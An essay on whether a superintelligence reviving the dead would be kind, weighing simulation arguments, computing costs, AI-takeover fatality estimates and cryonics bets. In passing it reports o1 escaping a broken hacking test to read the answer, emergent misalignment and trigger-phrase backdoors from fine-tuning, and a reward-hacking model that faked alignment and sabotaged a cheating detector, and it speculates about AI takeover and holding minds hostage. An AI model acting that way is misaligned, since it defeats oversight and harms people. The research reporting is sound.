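Pain may be the easiest moral subject for any mind to understand. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his own future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad as it would on any other day. Parfit thinks this man is irrational even if he makes no mistake about the facts. A superintelligence that was indifferent to pain in simulated minds might likewise be ignoring a reason to care about it.

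A man who doesn't mind future pain if it falls on a Tuesday could still be an excellent planner, and might skillfully arrange to have his dental appointments on Tuesdays. Bostrom's thesis is only about this kind of intelligence. He points out that even if moral truths exist and move everyone who fully grasps them, a being could be brilliant at planning but lack some other ability it needs to grasp them.

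Kantians try to derive morality from the nature of action. Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must value their own capacity to do so, and can't consistently deny its value in others. David Enoch replies that a being might not care whether it counted as an agent in her sense. It could do something very similar to acting for reasons without the commitments she thinks come with it, and that would be enough for it to run a simulated hell.

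The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it doesn't show that a cruel or indifferent superintelligence is likely, or that intelligence never makes a mind kinder. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about revived people could use its intelligence to find out what hurt them, and might notice that it was ignoring some who suffered just as much as those it helped. The reasoning that Singer compares to an escalator could then extend its concern much further, but only if it already cared about somebody.

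Even if a superintelligence knew and obeyed the moral truth, the fate of the dead would depend on what that truth was. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, it would punish some of them. If only total happiness matters, it might leave the shepherd dead and create happier people instead. But few moral theories would allow it to torture innocent people forever, so this argument would rule out the worst hells if its first three premises were true. I find the third premise the hardest to believe.

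### Simulators who may be simulated

A superintelligence that didn't care about morality might still behave ethically out of self-interest. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considers the possibility that simulators are themselves simulated, as their own simulators may be, down to a basement civilisation that nobody simulates. He suggests, in a passage reproduced in the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Nick Bostrom on Technology*, that this could make everyone behave better. If nobody can be sure of being in the basement, everybody has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the basement civilisation may then have a reason to behave ethically, which strengthens everyone else's reason in what Bostrom calls a "truly virtuous circle".

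A superintelligence that revived the dead by rerunning human history would be running ancestor simulations. Bostrom's argument implies that a civilisation that runs many of these is probably living in one, so the superintelligence would have a particular reason to worry that it was in a simulation too. A superintelligence that only ran preserved brains would have less evidence of this.

But it would also need to know what its simulators wanted. Suppose it would gain *g* by mistreating the people it had revived. Let *p* be the probability that it is in a simulation whose owners judge its behaviour. Let *k* be the share of these owners who reward kindness, *c* the share who reward cruelty, and *R* the size of the reward. Kindness pays if

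*p* × (*k* − *c*) × *R* > *g*

For example, suppose the superintelligence would gain 1 point by mistreating people, the probability of such a simulation is 10%, and the reward is worth 1,000 points. If 3% of the owners reward kindness and 1% reward cruelty, being kind has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 2 points, more than the 1 point it would gain by mistreating them. If the two shares are equal, the expected value of being kind is zero however large the reward is, and if they are reversed, being cruel has the higher expected value.

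Critics of Pascal's wager raise the same difficulty. Pascal argued that we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics reply that some other god might reward disbelief. Unknown simulators could likewise reward almost anything. They might want obedience or entertainment, or they might want to use their computer as efficiently as possible, in which case deleting the revived might be the best way to please them.

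There are some reasons to expect more simulators to reward kindness than cruelty. They might be testing which superintelligences they could trust with more power, and they probably wouldn't trust any that tormented weaker minds. They might also encourage kindness in the hope that their own simulators would judge them favorably for it.

But the superintelligence could also learn something about its possible simulators from its own history. If it is in a simulation, they let conscious people live through the Black Death, or at least remember living through it. They may intend to make up for it afterwards, as Turchin's superintelligence would. Otherwise, they don't seem to object strongly to suffering in the minds they run.

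Bostrom's circle also depends on what most civilisations expect at the start, because it would strengthen whatever expectation that was. If most expect their simulators to reward kindness, they have a reason to be kind, and some may reward kindness in the civilisations they simulate. If they expect indifference, they have no reason to reward it, so their expectation will tend to be correct. Expectations of cruelty could sustain themselves in the same way.

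### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024), a draft paper, extends the idea beyond simulators to the "cosmic host", meaning whoever has the most influence over the universe at large. The host might include simulators, advanced aliens or superintelligences that already exist elsewhere. Bostrom suggests that their preferences or agreements may amount to cosmic norms. We may then have both moral and prudential reasons to build a superintelligence that follows these norms, which would make it what he calls a good cosmic citizen.

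Such a host could solve the shepherd's problem in the prisoner's dilemma by retaliating on his behalf. The superintelligence scores 5 for cheating him and 3 for cooperating, so it would do better to cooperate if the host fined it more than 2 points each time it cheated. If the host noticed only one offence in ten, the fine would have to be more than 20 points.

But the host would have to want to protect him. If cosmic norms are agreements among powerful beings, they may protect only those strong enough to negotiate them. Bostrom also warns against caring only about humans and other life on earth, which he compares to individual selfishness. A good cosmic citizen might therefore decide that the host had better uses for its computers than reviving dead humans. The preferences that Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* quotes from the paper are instead about building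 superintelligence. Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build it, and might want it soon, since delay makes it more likely that nobody ever will.

The LessWrong post *What can we say about the cosmic host* asks whether Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host is mostly unfalsifiable. It argues that he relies on poorly supported assumptions about what superintelligences would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether advanced minds would come to think alike. If advanced minds did think alike, a superintelligence might be able to work out the host's norms by examining its own. Otherwise it would have to find the host and learn the norms from it, and nobody has yet found any sign of a host.

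## Would a little kindness be enough, and could it be built in?

In his second argument for kindness, Tipler wrote that if the Omega Point waits long enough before reviving the dead, then bringing everyone back, guiding them to perfection and keeping them forever will take only a tiny share of its computing power. Doing good will take hardly more resources than doing evil, so he thought we could reasonably count on the Omega Point to do good.

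The argument also works without a collapsing universe. A superintelligence that controlled the energy output of one ordinary star could revive the dead with a tiny fraction of it, so it might think this worth doing even if it cared about them only very slightly.

### What it would cost

Suppose a superintelligence runs 117 billion simulated minds, each mind needs 10^18 operations a second, and each operation takes 10^-15 joules. The power it needs is

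(1.17 × 10^11) × 10^18 × 10^-15 ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 watts

That is about six times as much power as humanity uses now, but only about three parts in ten trillion of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts.

The number of people is the safest of the three assumptions. The Population Reference Bureau, an American demographic institute, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born, including the roughly eight billion alive today. It had to guess the birth rate for most of prehistory, but if the true number were twice as high, the resources needed would only double.

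The energy figure assumes better computers than we have. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10^-13 joules per operation, 700 times the assumed amount. If the superintelligence had to use H100s, running the dead would take about half the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is only 2 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. Much more efficient machines are physically possible, since the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

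The number of operations is much less certain because nobody knows how much detail a brain simulation needs. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power required at several levels of detail. Tipler's estimate for a human-type mind is far lower than any of theirs, at 10 to 1,000 gigaflops, or at most 10^12 operations a second.

| What the simulation includes | Operations per second for each mind | Power for everyone (watts) | Share of the Sun's output |
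|---|---|---|---|
| Tipler's highest figure | 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^8 | 3 × 10^-19 |
| Neurons firing and signalling | 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^-13 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^-9 |
| The chemistry of each cell | 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^-6 |
| Every individual molecule | 10^43 | 1.2 × 10^39 | 3 trillion Suns |

Running everyone who has ever lived would take one small power station if Tipler were right, but more power than a whole galaxy could supply if the simulation had to follow every molecule. A superintelligence probably wouldn't need much more than the 1,000 watts per mind that the middle assumption of 10^18 operations allows, since a living brain runs on about 20 watts.

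These figures leave out the surroundings and the work of finding out who the dead were. If the scenery took a thousand times as much computing as the minds, the share would rise to 3 × 10^-10. Bostrom's higher estimate for all the brain activity in human history was 10^36 operations, which would take 10^21 joules. The Sun gives off that much in about three millionths of a second, so a superintelligence could rerun history a million times on less than three seconds of sunlight. Turchin considers a more demanding method, in which tiny machines steer living bodies through a physical re-enactment of the past, and thinks that even this would need no more than one solar system. Enumeration is the only method that would still take too many resources.

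### Cheap heaven, cheap hell

A thousand watts will run a simulated mind whether its surroundings are pleasant or painful. Tipler is therefore right that treating resurrected people well would take only slightly more resources than treating them badly, but this gives a superintelligence no reason to treat them well. He also leaves out the option that uses the fewest resources, which is not to resurrect anyone.

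If reviving the dead took very little of a superintelligence's power, caring slightly about them might be enough to make it do so, but slightly enjoying cruelty might also be enough to make it revive them for torture. A superintelligence that didn't care either way would have no reason to use even a trillionth of its power on them.

A weak motive may not be enough, however, even when it points the right way. Let *x* be the share of its resources that a superintelligence spends on its main goal, *y* the share it spends on the dead, and *k* how much it cares about them. Suppose it tries to make this sum as large as possible:

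log *x* + *k* log *y*

The best value of *y* is *k* / (1 + *k*), which is almost exactly *k* when *k* is small. A superintelligence that cared one trillionth as much about the dead as about its main goal would spend a trillionth of its resources on them. If it had one Sun, that would be three times what it needed. But if it maximised *x* + *ky* instead, it would spend nothing on the dead, because a watt spent on its main goal would always be worth more than a watt spent on them.

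The logarithms matter because they represent diminishing returns. With the first sum, the superintelligence gains less and less from each extra watt it spends on its main goal, but a great deal from the first watt it spends on the dead. A superintelligence that wanted as many paperclips as possible might instead value the trillionth paperclip as much as the first, in which case a tiny amount of kindness would never affect what it did.

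The superintelligence's other motives could also involve the dead. Suppose it spent a trillionth of its resources on giving people happy lives and a billionth on experiments with conscious copies of them. If each life took the same resources, it would run a thousand people in experiments for every one it gave a happy life, even though it was a little kind.

### Would a superintelligence spare a trillionth?

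AI researchers have argued about tiny amounts of kindness mainly because they want to know what would happen to living people if a superintelligence took over the world and cared mostly about other things.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, took the hopeful side in a 2023 exchange. He argued that humans would use more than a millionth of their resources to protect weaker creatures' preferences, as long as this didn't get in the way of anything important. Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, so he thought it strange to be confident that an AI would care less than a trillionth as much about weaker creatures as about its main goals. A mind with many messy preferences has many chances to include a kind one. AIs also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well.

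Christiano wasn't claiming that an AI takeover would be safe. He thought it had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that there are many ways to care about weak creatures, and that most of them wouldn't give us what we want. An AI might grant people's wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would survive. It might also prefer something close to helping us over actually helping us. Soares doubted that humans who met a young alien species would simply give the aliens what they wanted, because he thought we would be tempted to teach them about friendship first.

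Christiano answered that most people trying to help someone would notice if that person hated the help, and would try something else. Soares still disagreed, but he moved a little towards thinking that an AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

This would have both benefits and risks for the dead. Christiano was discussing kindness towards creatures that already exist, have preferences and can object. The twelfth-century shepherd can't tell a superintelligence what he wants until it has revived him, and by then it will have decided what sort of mind to give him. An AI inclined to warp people could most easily do this to someone it had to invent anyway.

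Human kindness to the dead is also harder to measure. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is a little over a hundred dollars, and people spend far more than that on graves and memorials, but mostly for people they knew or for their own comfort. Hardly anyone has spent money trying to revive a stranger who died centuries ago, though we can infer little from this about what people would do if they could.

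In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that we can't rely on a superintelligence to spare us just because doing so would take little of its resources. He imagines one surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight could reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by a fraction of 4.5 × 10^-10. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. Yudkowsky's point is that whether a superintelligence leaves the gap depends almost entirely on whether it wants to.

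On this scale, running the dead would be like Arnault spending about five cents. But if he spent five cents at a time on random things, he would run out of money after about three trillion purchases. There are far more than three trillion things a superintelligence could do with the resources needed to revive us, so it would be very unlikely to revive us without a reason.

Some people hope for an unambitious superintelligence that would take what it needed and leave everyone else in peace. Yudkowsky thinks companies won't stop at an AI like this, because they can make more money from one that doesn't give up on hard problems. He gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 report on its model o1. During a hacking test, the computer o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found another way into the test system, started a new copy of the target and read the answer from its records.

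Even if Yudkowsky is wrong, an unambitious superintelligence would help only the living. They could survive if it left them alone, but bringing back the dead would be an enormous project.

### Putting numbers on it

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research thinks Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about extinction. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates what would happen to people after a takeover. He thinks keeping everyone physically alive would probably reduce the AIs' eventual resources by less than a billionth, mostly by slowing their industrial expansion a little. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce them by around a trillionth.

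Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He allows a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves a roughly 70% chance that it would save us from their industrial expansion. Some people might still die because killing them made the takeover easier, or because the AIs wanted them dead. Altogether, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

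He describes these as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A commenter who accepted most of the reasoning thought there was at most a 10% to 15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Nobody has evidence that could show which of them is closer to the truth.

Much of the danger in Greenblatt's estimates wouldn't affect people who were already dead. They can't resist a takeover, so the AIs would have no need to kill them. The rest of the danger depends on his reasons why a small motive might fail.

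One reason is impatience. If an AI cared much more about this month than about next year, it might not slow its expansion to save anyone. It could put off reviving the dead until it had plenty of computing power to spare, because a stored scan needs no food or sunlight. But it would have to save their brains, bones and letters before its machines took the Earth apart.

Competition could also eliminate an AI's kindness. If several AIs were racing to expand, one that protected humans at the start might fall behind. Giving up a trillionth of its resources later would hardly matter, though. An AI that did this every time its resources doubled would need about 700 billion doublings before it had half as much as a rival that didn't, and the universe has room for only a few hundred. But nothing would protect such a weak motive either. If the AI built a successor and failed to pass the motive on,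 the successor would compete just as well.

Greenblatt also points out that people and organisations rarely get round to very small priorities, even those that would take few resources. An AI might care slightly about humans and never act on it. Living people could at least remind it that they exist, which the dead could not do.

### Keeping minds to sell

An AI that didn't care about anyone might still keep human minds to sell them. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions that an AI might store us and sell us to aliens a billion years later. Greenblatt gives such trades as one reason for his 85%, and thinks only a tiny fraction of other civilisations would have to be interested.

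An AI could store a mind without running it, and this would take little hardware. Tipler's estimate of 10^15 bits per mind is about 125 terabytes, which would fit on five large hard drives. The easiest people to keep would be those whose brains were already in storage when the AI took over, because it could scan them without having to reconstruct anything.

But the aliens would have to want humans in particular. The commenter on Greenblatt's post objected that kind aliens might be just as happy to create a trillion cheerful beings of another sort. Even if they wanted humans, they might want only a few as a sample.

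They would also have trouble checking what they were buying. By then the Earth might be gone, and the only records of the shepherd would be the AI's own. The AI could sell them a plausible medieval shepherd who had never existed. An honest AI that had guessed most of the shepherd's mind would be selling almost the same thing.

Selling the minds wouldn't guarantee them good treatment, because the highest bidder might want research subjects. And if the AI learned that the aliens hated suffering, then instead of selling the minds, it might threaten to hurt them.

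Another kind of trade doesn't require the parties to meet. If humanity builds a superintelligence that does what we want, we could use it to simulate AIs that have just taken over the world, and reward the ones that spare their humans. A real AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations, so it might spare people for the sake of the reward. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on an online forum in 2007. The idea is a version of Bostrom's argument about simulated simulators, except that here we know roughly what the simulators would want.

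Soares has argued that this won't save us. Greenblatt is more hopeful, but allows that survivors elsewhere might have better uses for their resources than helping us. They may also have too little to offer if very few versions of humanity survive, as the commenter on Greenblatt's post expects.

The trade makes even less sense for the long dead. Suppose the many-worlds interpretation is right, and humanity builds a kind superintelligence in one branch and a hostile one in another. If the branches separated in this century, a person who died centuries ago left the same traces in both. The kind superintelligence could revive that person about as accurately as the hostile one could, so trading with the hostile one would only produce another copy. The trade is needed only for people who were born, or lived part of their lives, after the branches separated.

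### Would the dead have a say?

Building a superintelligence to care about the dead would be safer than just hoping that it will. Its designers would then have to decide what it should want for the dead.

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a goal called *coherent extrapolated volition*. He illustrated it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. If the diamond is in box B, a helper who knew this would give him box B. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to do something similar for humanity. It would work out what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more like the people we wish we were. It would then act where these wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. He thought it should need much stronger agreement to do something than to refrain from it.

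The AI could include the wishes of the dead in what it extrapolates, or it could help the dead only because the living would want it to.

Yudkowsky later suggested extrapolating the wishes of everyone alive when the AI starts. He reasoned that if people would care about some other group after thinking it through, the AI would take that group's welfare into account. On this plan the dead, like animals, would count only if the living would care about them. A woman who died last year could rely on her children's wishes, but the shepherd would have to rely on strangers. They might care about him more if they knew more, which could include what his life had been like.

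If the AI counted the dead as well, they would outnumber the living by about thirteen to one. Many of them died as infants and had hardly any wishes to extrapolate. The AI would have to reconstruct the shepherd's mind before it could work out what he would have wanted, and if it invented most of his mind, it would be inventing his vote too. A detailed enough reconstruction might also be conscious, so the AI might have to revive him before it could learn whether he wanted that.

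Yudkowsky's preference for caution would make a hell unlikely, because even if some people still wanted one after thinking it through, others would object. But it might also prevent a heaven, because people who believed that only God should raise the dead, or who would rather use the resources for new people, might disagree with everyone else strongly enough that the AI would resurrect no one.

Nobody knows how to put such a goal into a machine. Yudkowsky came to think we should attempt it only with an AI that we could already align very reliably. To pursue the goal, the AI would also have to understand in detail what people want, and that knowledge would be the most dangerous for it to have if an error reversed the goal.

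### What training has shown so far

Developers train today's AIs on a huge amount of text and then reward them for answers the developers approve of, rather than giving them a formula for what to value. The resulting models usually seem kind, but researchers have found that a small amount of further training can change this in surprising ways.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and got code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or human beings. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of its answers included the claim that AIs should enslave humans. When the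 researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to a dinner party, it once listed Goebbels, Göring and Himmler and praised their ideas.

The researchers also trained models on a second set of examples, in which the code was equally unsafe but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. These models didn't become hostile, so the researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. They trained another model to write unsafe code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. It gave hostile answers when the phrase was there and seemed normal otherwise, so someone who didn't know the phrase could have tested it and found nothing wrong.

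Other researchers soon produced the same effect without any code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in very small models. A team at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with villainous characters and grew stronger when the model became misaligned. The team reversed the misalignment by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

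These models had all learned from deliberately bad examples. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary training. Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests that it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour and to cooperate with imaginary hackers. When the researchers asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12% of the time.

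Anthropic's researchers then gave the model standard training in good behaviour. It behaved well in conversations that resembled this training, but was still misaligned when it worked on tasks by itself. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better, reducing the misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model still cheated, but apparently no longer learned from cheating that it was the sort of AI that does bad things.

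The results suggest that a model's good behaviour in different areas is connected, so training it to be kind to the living might also make it kind to the dead. But the same connections could mean that a mistake in an unrelated area makes it less kind.

The experiments also don't show how a superintelligence would treat anyone. Betley and colleagues mostly measured models' written answers to questions, and a model that praises Himmler once may give a harmless answer when asked the same question again. A superintelligence might have more stable goals, and its developers might train it with methods that don't exist yet.

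Good behaviour in present models is no better as evidence. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It might act nicely because its training rewarded that, for instance, and stop when it could get what it wanted another way. Developers could correct a present model that mistreated its users, but by the time a superintelligence could revive the dead, there might be nobody left who could correct it.

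## Should the prospect change what people do now?

People today can decide what to leave behind for a superintelligence to work with, even though they can't determine what it will want. They can pay a company to preserve their brains after death, keep diaries and recordings, or write down that they don't want anyone to revive them.

Robert Ettinger, who proposed cryonics in the 1960s, thought preservation was an easy choice. If it failed, the person would stay dead, as they would if buried, and if it worked, they would get a new life. Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, calls this the standard argument and notes that advocates have repeated it ever since. If this argument is right, preservation can't turn out worse than burial, apart from the price, usually $80,000 or more.

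Story objects that a preserved person can't choose who revives them. They might wake in what he calls a trap, a life that has permanently stopped being worth living and that they can't leave. Future researchers might study them painfully, or a company might run them in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed and refuse to let them go. Over 50 years, they would live through 500,000 years of tedium. Story doesn't say how likely any of this is. He argues that a realistic possibility of it is enough to make preservation a gamble, and he leaves open whether it is a good one.

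### Weighing heaven against hell

Suppose staying dead scores 0, heaven scores 1 and hell scores −*k*. If preservation gives someone a probability *g* of heaven and *b* of hell, its expected value is

*g* − *k* × *b*

The expected value of preservation is positive only if *g* / *b* is greater than *k*, where *g* is the probability of heaven, *b* is the probability of hell, and *k* is how many times as bad hell would be as heaven would be good. Someone who sets *k* at 100 should therefore choose preservation only if they think heaven is more than 100 times as likely as hell. They might choose 100 because they think a day of the worst pain outweighs 100 days of great happiness, or because they expect hell to last longer.

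The table shows the result for someone who thinks preservation has a 5% chance of leading to heaven. To keep the numbers readable, heaven scores 100 points.

| Chance of hell | Hell as bad as heaven is good | Hell 100 times as bad | Hell 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.99 | 4 | −95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9 | −5 | −995 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | −95 | −9,995 |

In the middle column, preservation goes from a good bet to a bad one when the chance of hell rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows enough about future superintelligences to say which figure is closer to the truth. An honest estimate might put the chance of heaven anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, and the chance of hell anywhere between 0.0001% and 1%. Within those ranges, heaven could be anywhere from a tenth as likely as hell to 100,000 times as likely.

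Better evidence about whether preservation works wouldn't help people much in deciding whether to be preserved. Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds* describes a survey in which doctors put the chance of successful revival at 25.5%. The typical reader of one blog popular with cryonics enthusiasts put it at 1%. But a hostile superintelligence needs an intact brain as much as a kind one does. If preservation is 25 times as likely to work, the best and worst outcomes of revival both become 25 times as likely, so a choice that was already bad on balance becomes worse.

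If heaven could last forever and hell couldn't, even the smallest chance of heaven would justify preservation. The bioethicist David Shaw argues along these lines, comparing cryonics to Pascal's wager because its possible benefits are virtually infinite. If only hell could last forever, the same reasoning would justify refusing preservation. If both could, the expected value would be undefined.

One way round this is to compare heaven and hell after a thousand years, then a million, and so on. If both run at the same speed, the 100 to 1 rule gives the same result every time. But if the hostile side ran its simulation 10,000 times faster, heaven would have to be a million times as likely as hell. Another way is to care less about later years, since the person living through them will be less and less like the one who died. If each year counted 1% less than the year before, an endless heaven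 would be worth 100 times its first year, and an endless hell would be 100 times as bad as its first year. That makes the sum finite, but only for someone thinking about their own interests.

Story also doubts that we can put a value on living in the distant future. He compares it to having a first child, which teaches people what being a parent is like and also changes what they want. Someone living in 400 BCE couldn't have judged whether life in the present-day United States would be good for them. I think this doubt applies more to heaven than to hell, because people can know they wouldn't want centuries of agony without experiencing them, but may be wrong about which strange future they would enjoy.

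### Why people sign up or decline

Many more people like the idea of preservation than arrange it. *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra, 2021) found that 20% of 1,487 people were interested in signing up and 6% had decided to be preserved. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) found about the same level of interest among 249 Swiss adults, 86.7% of whom supported the right to choose preservation. Researchers at preservation organisations ran both surveys.

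Fear of a bad revival is common, but it is rarely the main obstacle to signing up for biostasis. According to *Interest in biostasis*, about half of respondents to a 2021 survey of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten were worried about it. Asked for their strongest reason against signing up, 15% chose this fear, 32% the lack of scientific evidence, and 24% the cost. A later survey of LessWrong users, which *Cryonics p(success) estimates* analyses, found that people's interest depended only weakly on whether they expected the procedure to work.

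Yudkowsky, who has signed up for cryonics, says that doing so shows at least a little hope in the future. In *Cryonics companies should let people make conditions for reawakening*, a LessWrong user explained that they had declined to sign up because a future society might refuse to let them end a life they hated. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, two American providers, had told the user that an uncaring world wouldn't bother to revive anyone. The user replied that they were more afraid of a well-meaning world, since people who think they are being kind can do great harm.

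In July 2023 the same user decided to sign up after all. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 90%, but thought a superintelligence might become kind without our help, as human beings had. Tertullian, an early Christian writer, thought the blessed would enjoy watching the damned suffer, whereas C. S. Lewis imagined the blessed working hard to save the damned. The user mentioned Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a two-thirds chance of another success after one success in one trial, but was less optimistic than that. The rule would give the same chance to anything that had succeeded in its only trial, so we can learn little from it about superintelligences.

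The user's 90% chance of catastrophe needn't count against preservation, because most of those catastrophes would leave the dead as they were. But suppose the other 10% of outcomes all led to heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Preservation would then be a bad bet if more than one in 900 of the catastrophes ended with a hostile superintelligence putting the preserved in hell.

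Annabelle asked in *Annabelle's Shortform* whether cryonics still makes sense if a misaligned superintelligence might revive people for its own purposes. A member of Alcor replied that such a being would find living people easier to use, because it would have to repair or reconstruct brains damaged by freezing. He accepted that preservation exposes people to the risk too. But he compared preserved people with living ones, while someone deciding what should happen after their death has to compare preservation with burial, and a buried brain would be even harder to use than a frozen one.

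Other people think hell is too unlikely to consider. In the discussion under *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, one commenter put its probability at the "noise level", along with fairy tales coming true. He wouldn't give it a number, because he thought that would let any sufficiently terrible threat control his decisions. This is a reasonable worry, but heaven is also an enormous outcome with an unknown and possibly tiny probability, so counting only one of them decides the question in advance.

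Commenters in the same discussion suggested less fantastic dangers. The first person revived would undergo the technique while it is still experimental. Scans might end up online, where students would run them for practice. A later society might decide to punish people for things that seemed normal in their own time, such as eating meat.

The post proposed that people write an "out-clause" listing events after which the organisation should stop storing their brain, such as the imminent arrival of a hostile AI. Commenters pointed out that a takeover might happen too fast for anyone to act, that the law might forbid ending storage, or that staff might misread the instructions. Alcor already lets members file a Statement of Revival Preferences, but says it can't guarantee that anyone will follow it. Such a statement could help a well-meaning society understand what someone wanted, but it wouldn't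 protect them from a superintelligence that doesn't care.

### Could refusing revival backfire?

Turchin argues that refusing revival for fear of a hostile superintelligence raises a person's chance of waking up in hell. Only kind superintelligences would respect the refusal, so hostile ones would make a larger share of that person's future copies. The argument holds if the chance of waking up as a particular copy is proportional to that copy's measure.

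Suppose kind superintelligences would make 990 copies of a woman from her preserved brain, and hostile ones would make 10. Without the brain, each would make only a fifth as many. In the last column, a happy copy scores 1 and a suffering copy scores −100.

| What she does | Happy copies | Suffering copies | Share who suffer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves her brain, doesn't refuse | 990 | 10 | 1% | −10 |
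| Preserves her brain, refuses revival | 0 | 10 | 100% | −1,000 |
| Leaves no brain, doesn't refuse | 198 | 2 | 1% | −2 |
| Leaves no brain, refuses revival | 0 | 2 | 100% | −200 |

As Turchin says, refusing raises the share of copies who suffer from 1% to 100%, but it doesn't change the number who suffer. From the first row to the last, the share rises a hundredfold while the number who suffer falls from ten to two.

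Turchin could reply that only the share matters, because she will never experience the worlds in which nobody revives her. But then, if every kind superintelligence respected her refusal, it would make no difference to her whether the hostile ones made two copies of her or two million. I don't think anyone who feared hell would accept that.

Still, the table gives her a reason to reconsider a written refusal, since it prevents every happy copy of her but none of the suffering ones. If she fears only hell, leaving no preserved brain protects her more than leaving instructions.

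Turchin concludes that if someone refuses to be revived, a kind superintelligence should work out what she would have wanted had she known how refusing would change her odds, rather than take her refusal literally. But if kind superintelligences reason this way, they will revive her anyway, so her refusal won't raise the share of her revivals by hostile ones. His paradox therefore arises only if kind superintelligences take refusals literally.

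### Diaries, recordings and other people's secrets

Records raise the same problem as preserved brains, since anything that helps a kind superintelligence reconstruct someone also helps a hostile one. Turchin recommends collecting DNA, video, a written biography and psychological test results, even if random generation could in theory recreate everybody, because the physics behind that idea may be wrong and perhaps no superintelligence will want to try it. Turchin and Chernyakov advise people to preserve as much as they can of whatever might carry their identity, since views about what identity depends on may change. This is good advice for someone who is confident that revival would be a benefit, but the risk from a hostile superintelligence makes it less clearly good for anyone else.

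Keeping records costs much less than cryonics, but its effect on anyone's chances of revival is smaller and harder to judge. Burning a diary would do little to hide a person whose messages are on other people's phones. A diary also describes people who never agreed to be in it. A woman who writes about her marriage every night for forty years leaves evidence about her husband, who may not want to be revived. I think most people's ordinary reasons for keeping or burning a diary outweigh these concerns.

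### Should the wishes of the dead be binding?

Some people would refuse to be brought back, even by a kind superintelligence. They may think that one life is enough, or that only God should raise the dead, and telling them about their odds doesn't answer either objection.

We usually respect people's wishes about their bodies and property after they die, partly so that the living can make plans and trust others to carry them out. A superintelligence might not need anybody's trust, but it would still have a reason to respect a person's refusal to be resurrected or simulated if it cared about people's control over their own lives.

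A superintelligence that briefly revived a refuser to ask whether she had changed her mind would already be doing what she had refused. Her answer would also be poor evidence. If living in the future changes what people want, as Story expects, she might be glad to be back without having been wrong to refuse. The superintelligence would also have chosen her surroundings, and perhaps the details of her personality, so it could have produced her gratitude. It could instead keep her records and wait, in case it later found a good reason to override her, but the records might then fall into hostile hands.

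More people have never said whether they want to be preserved than have refused. Thau (2020), in *Cryonics for all?*, asks why everyone shouldn't have preservation if it is a rational choice for those who can afford it. A public scheme that preserved people unless they objected would include those who never got round to the paperwork, but it would also take a gamble on behalf of many who had never thought about it.

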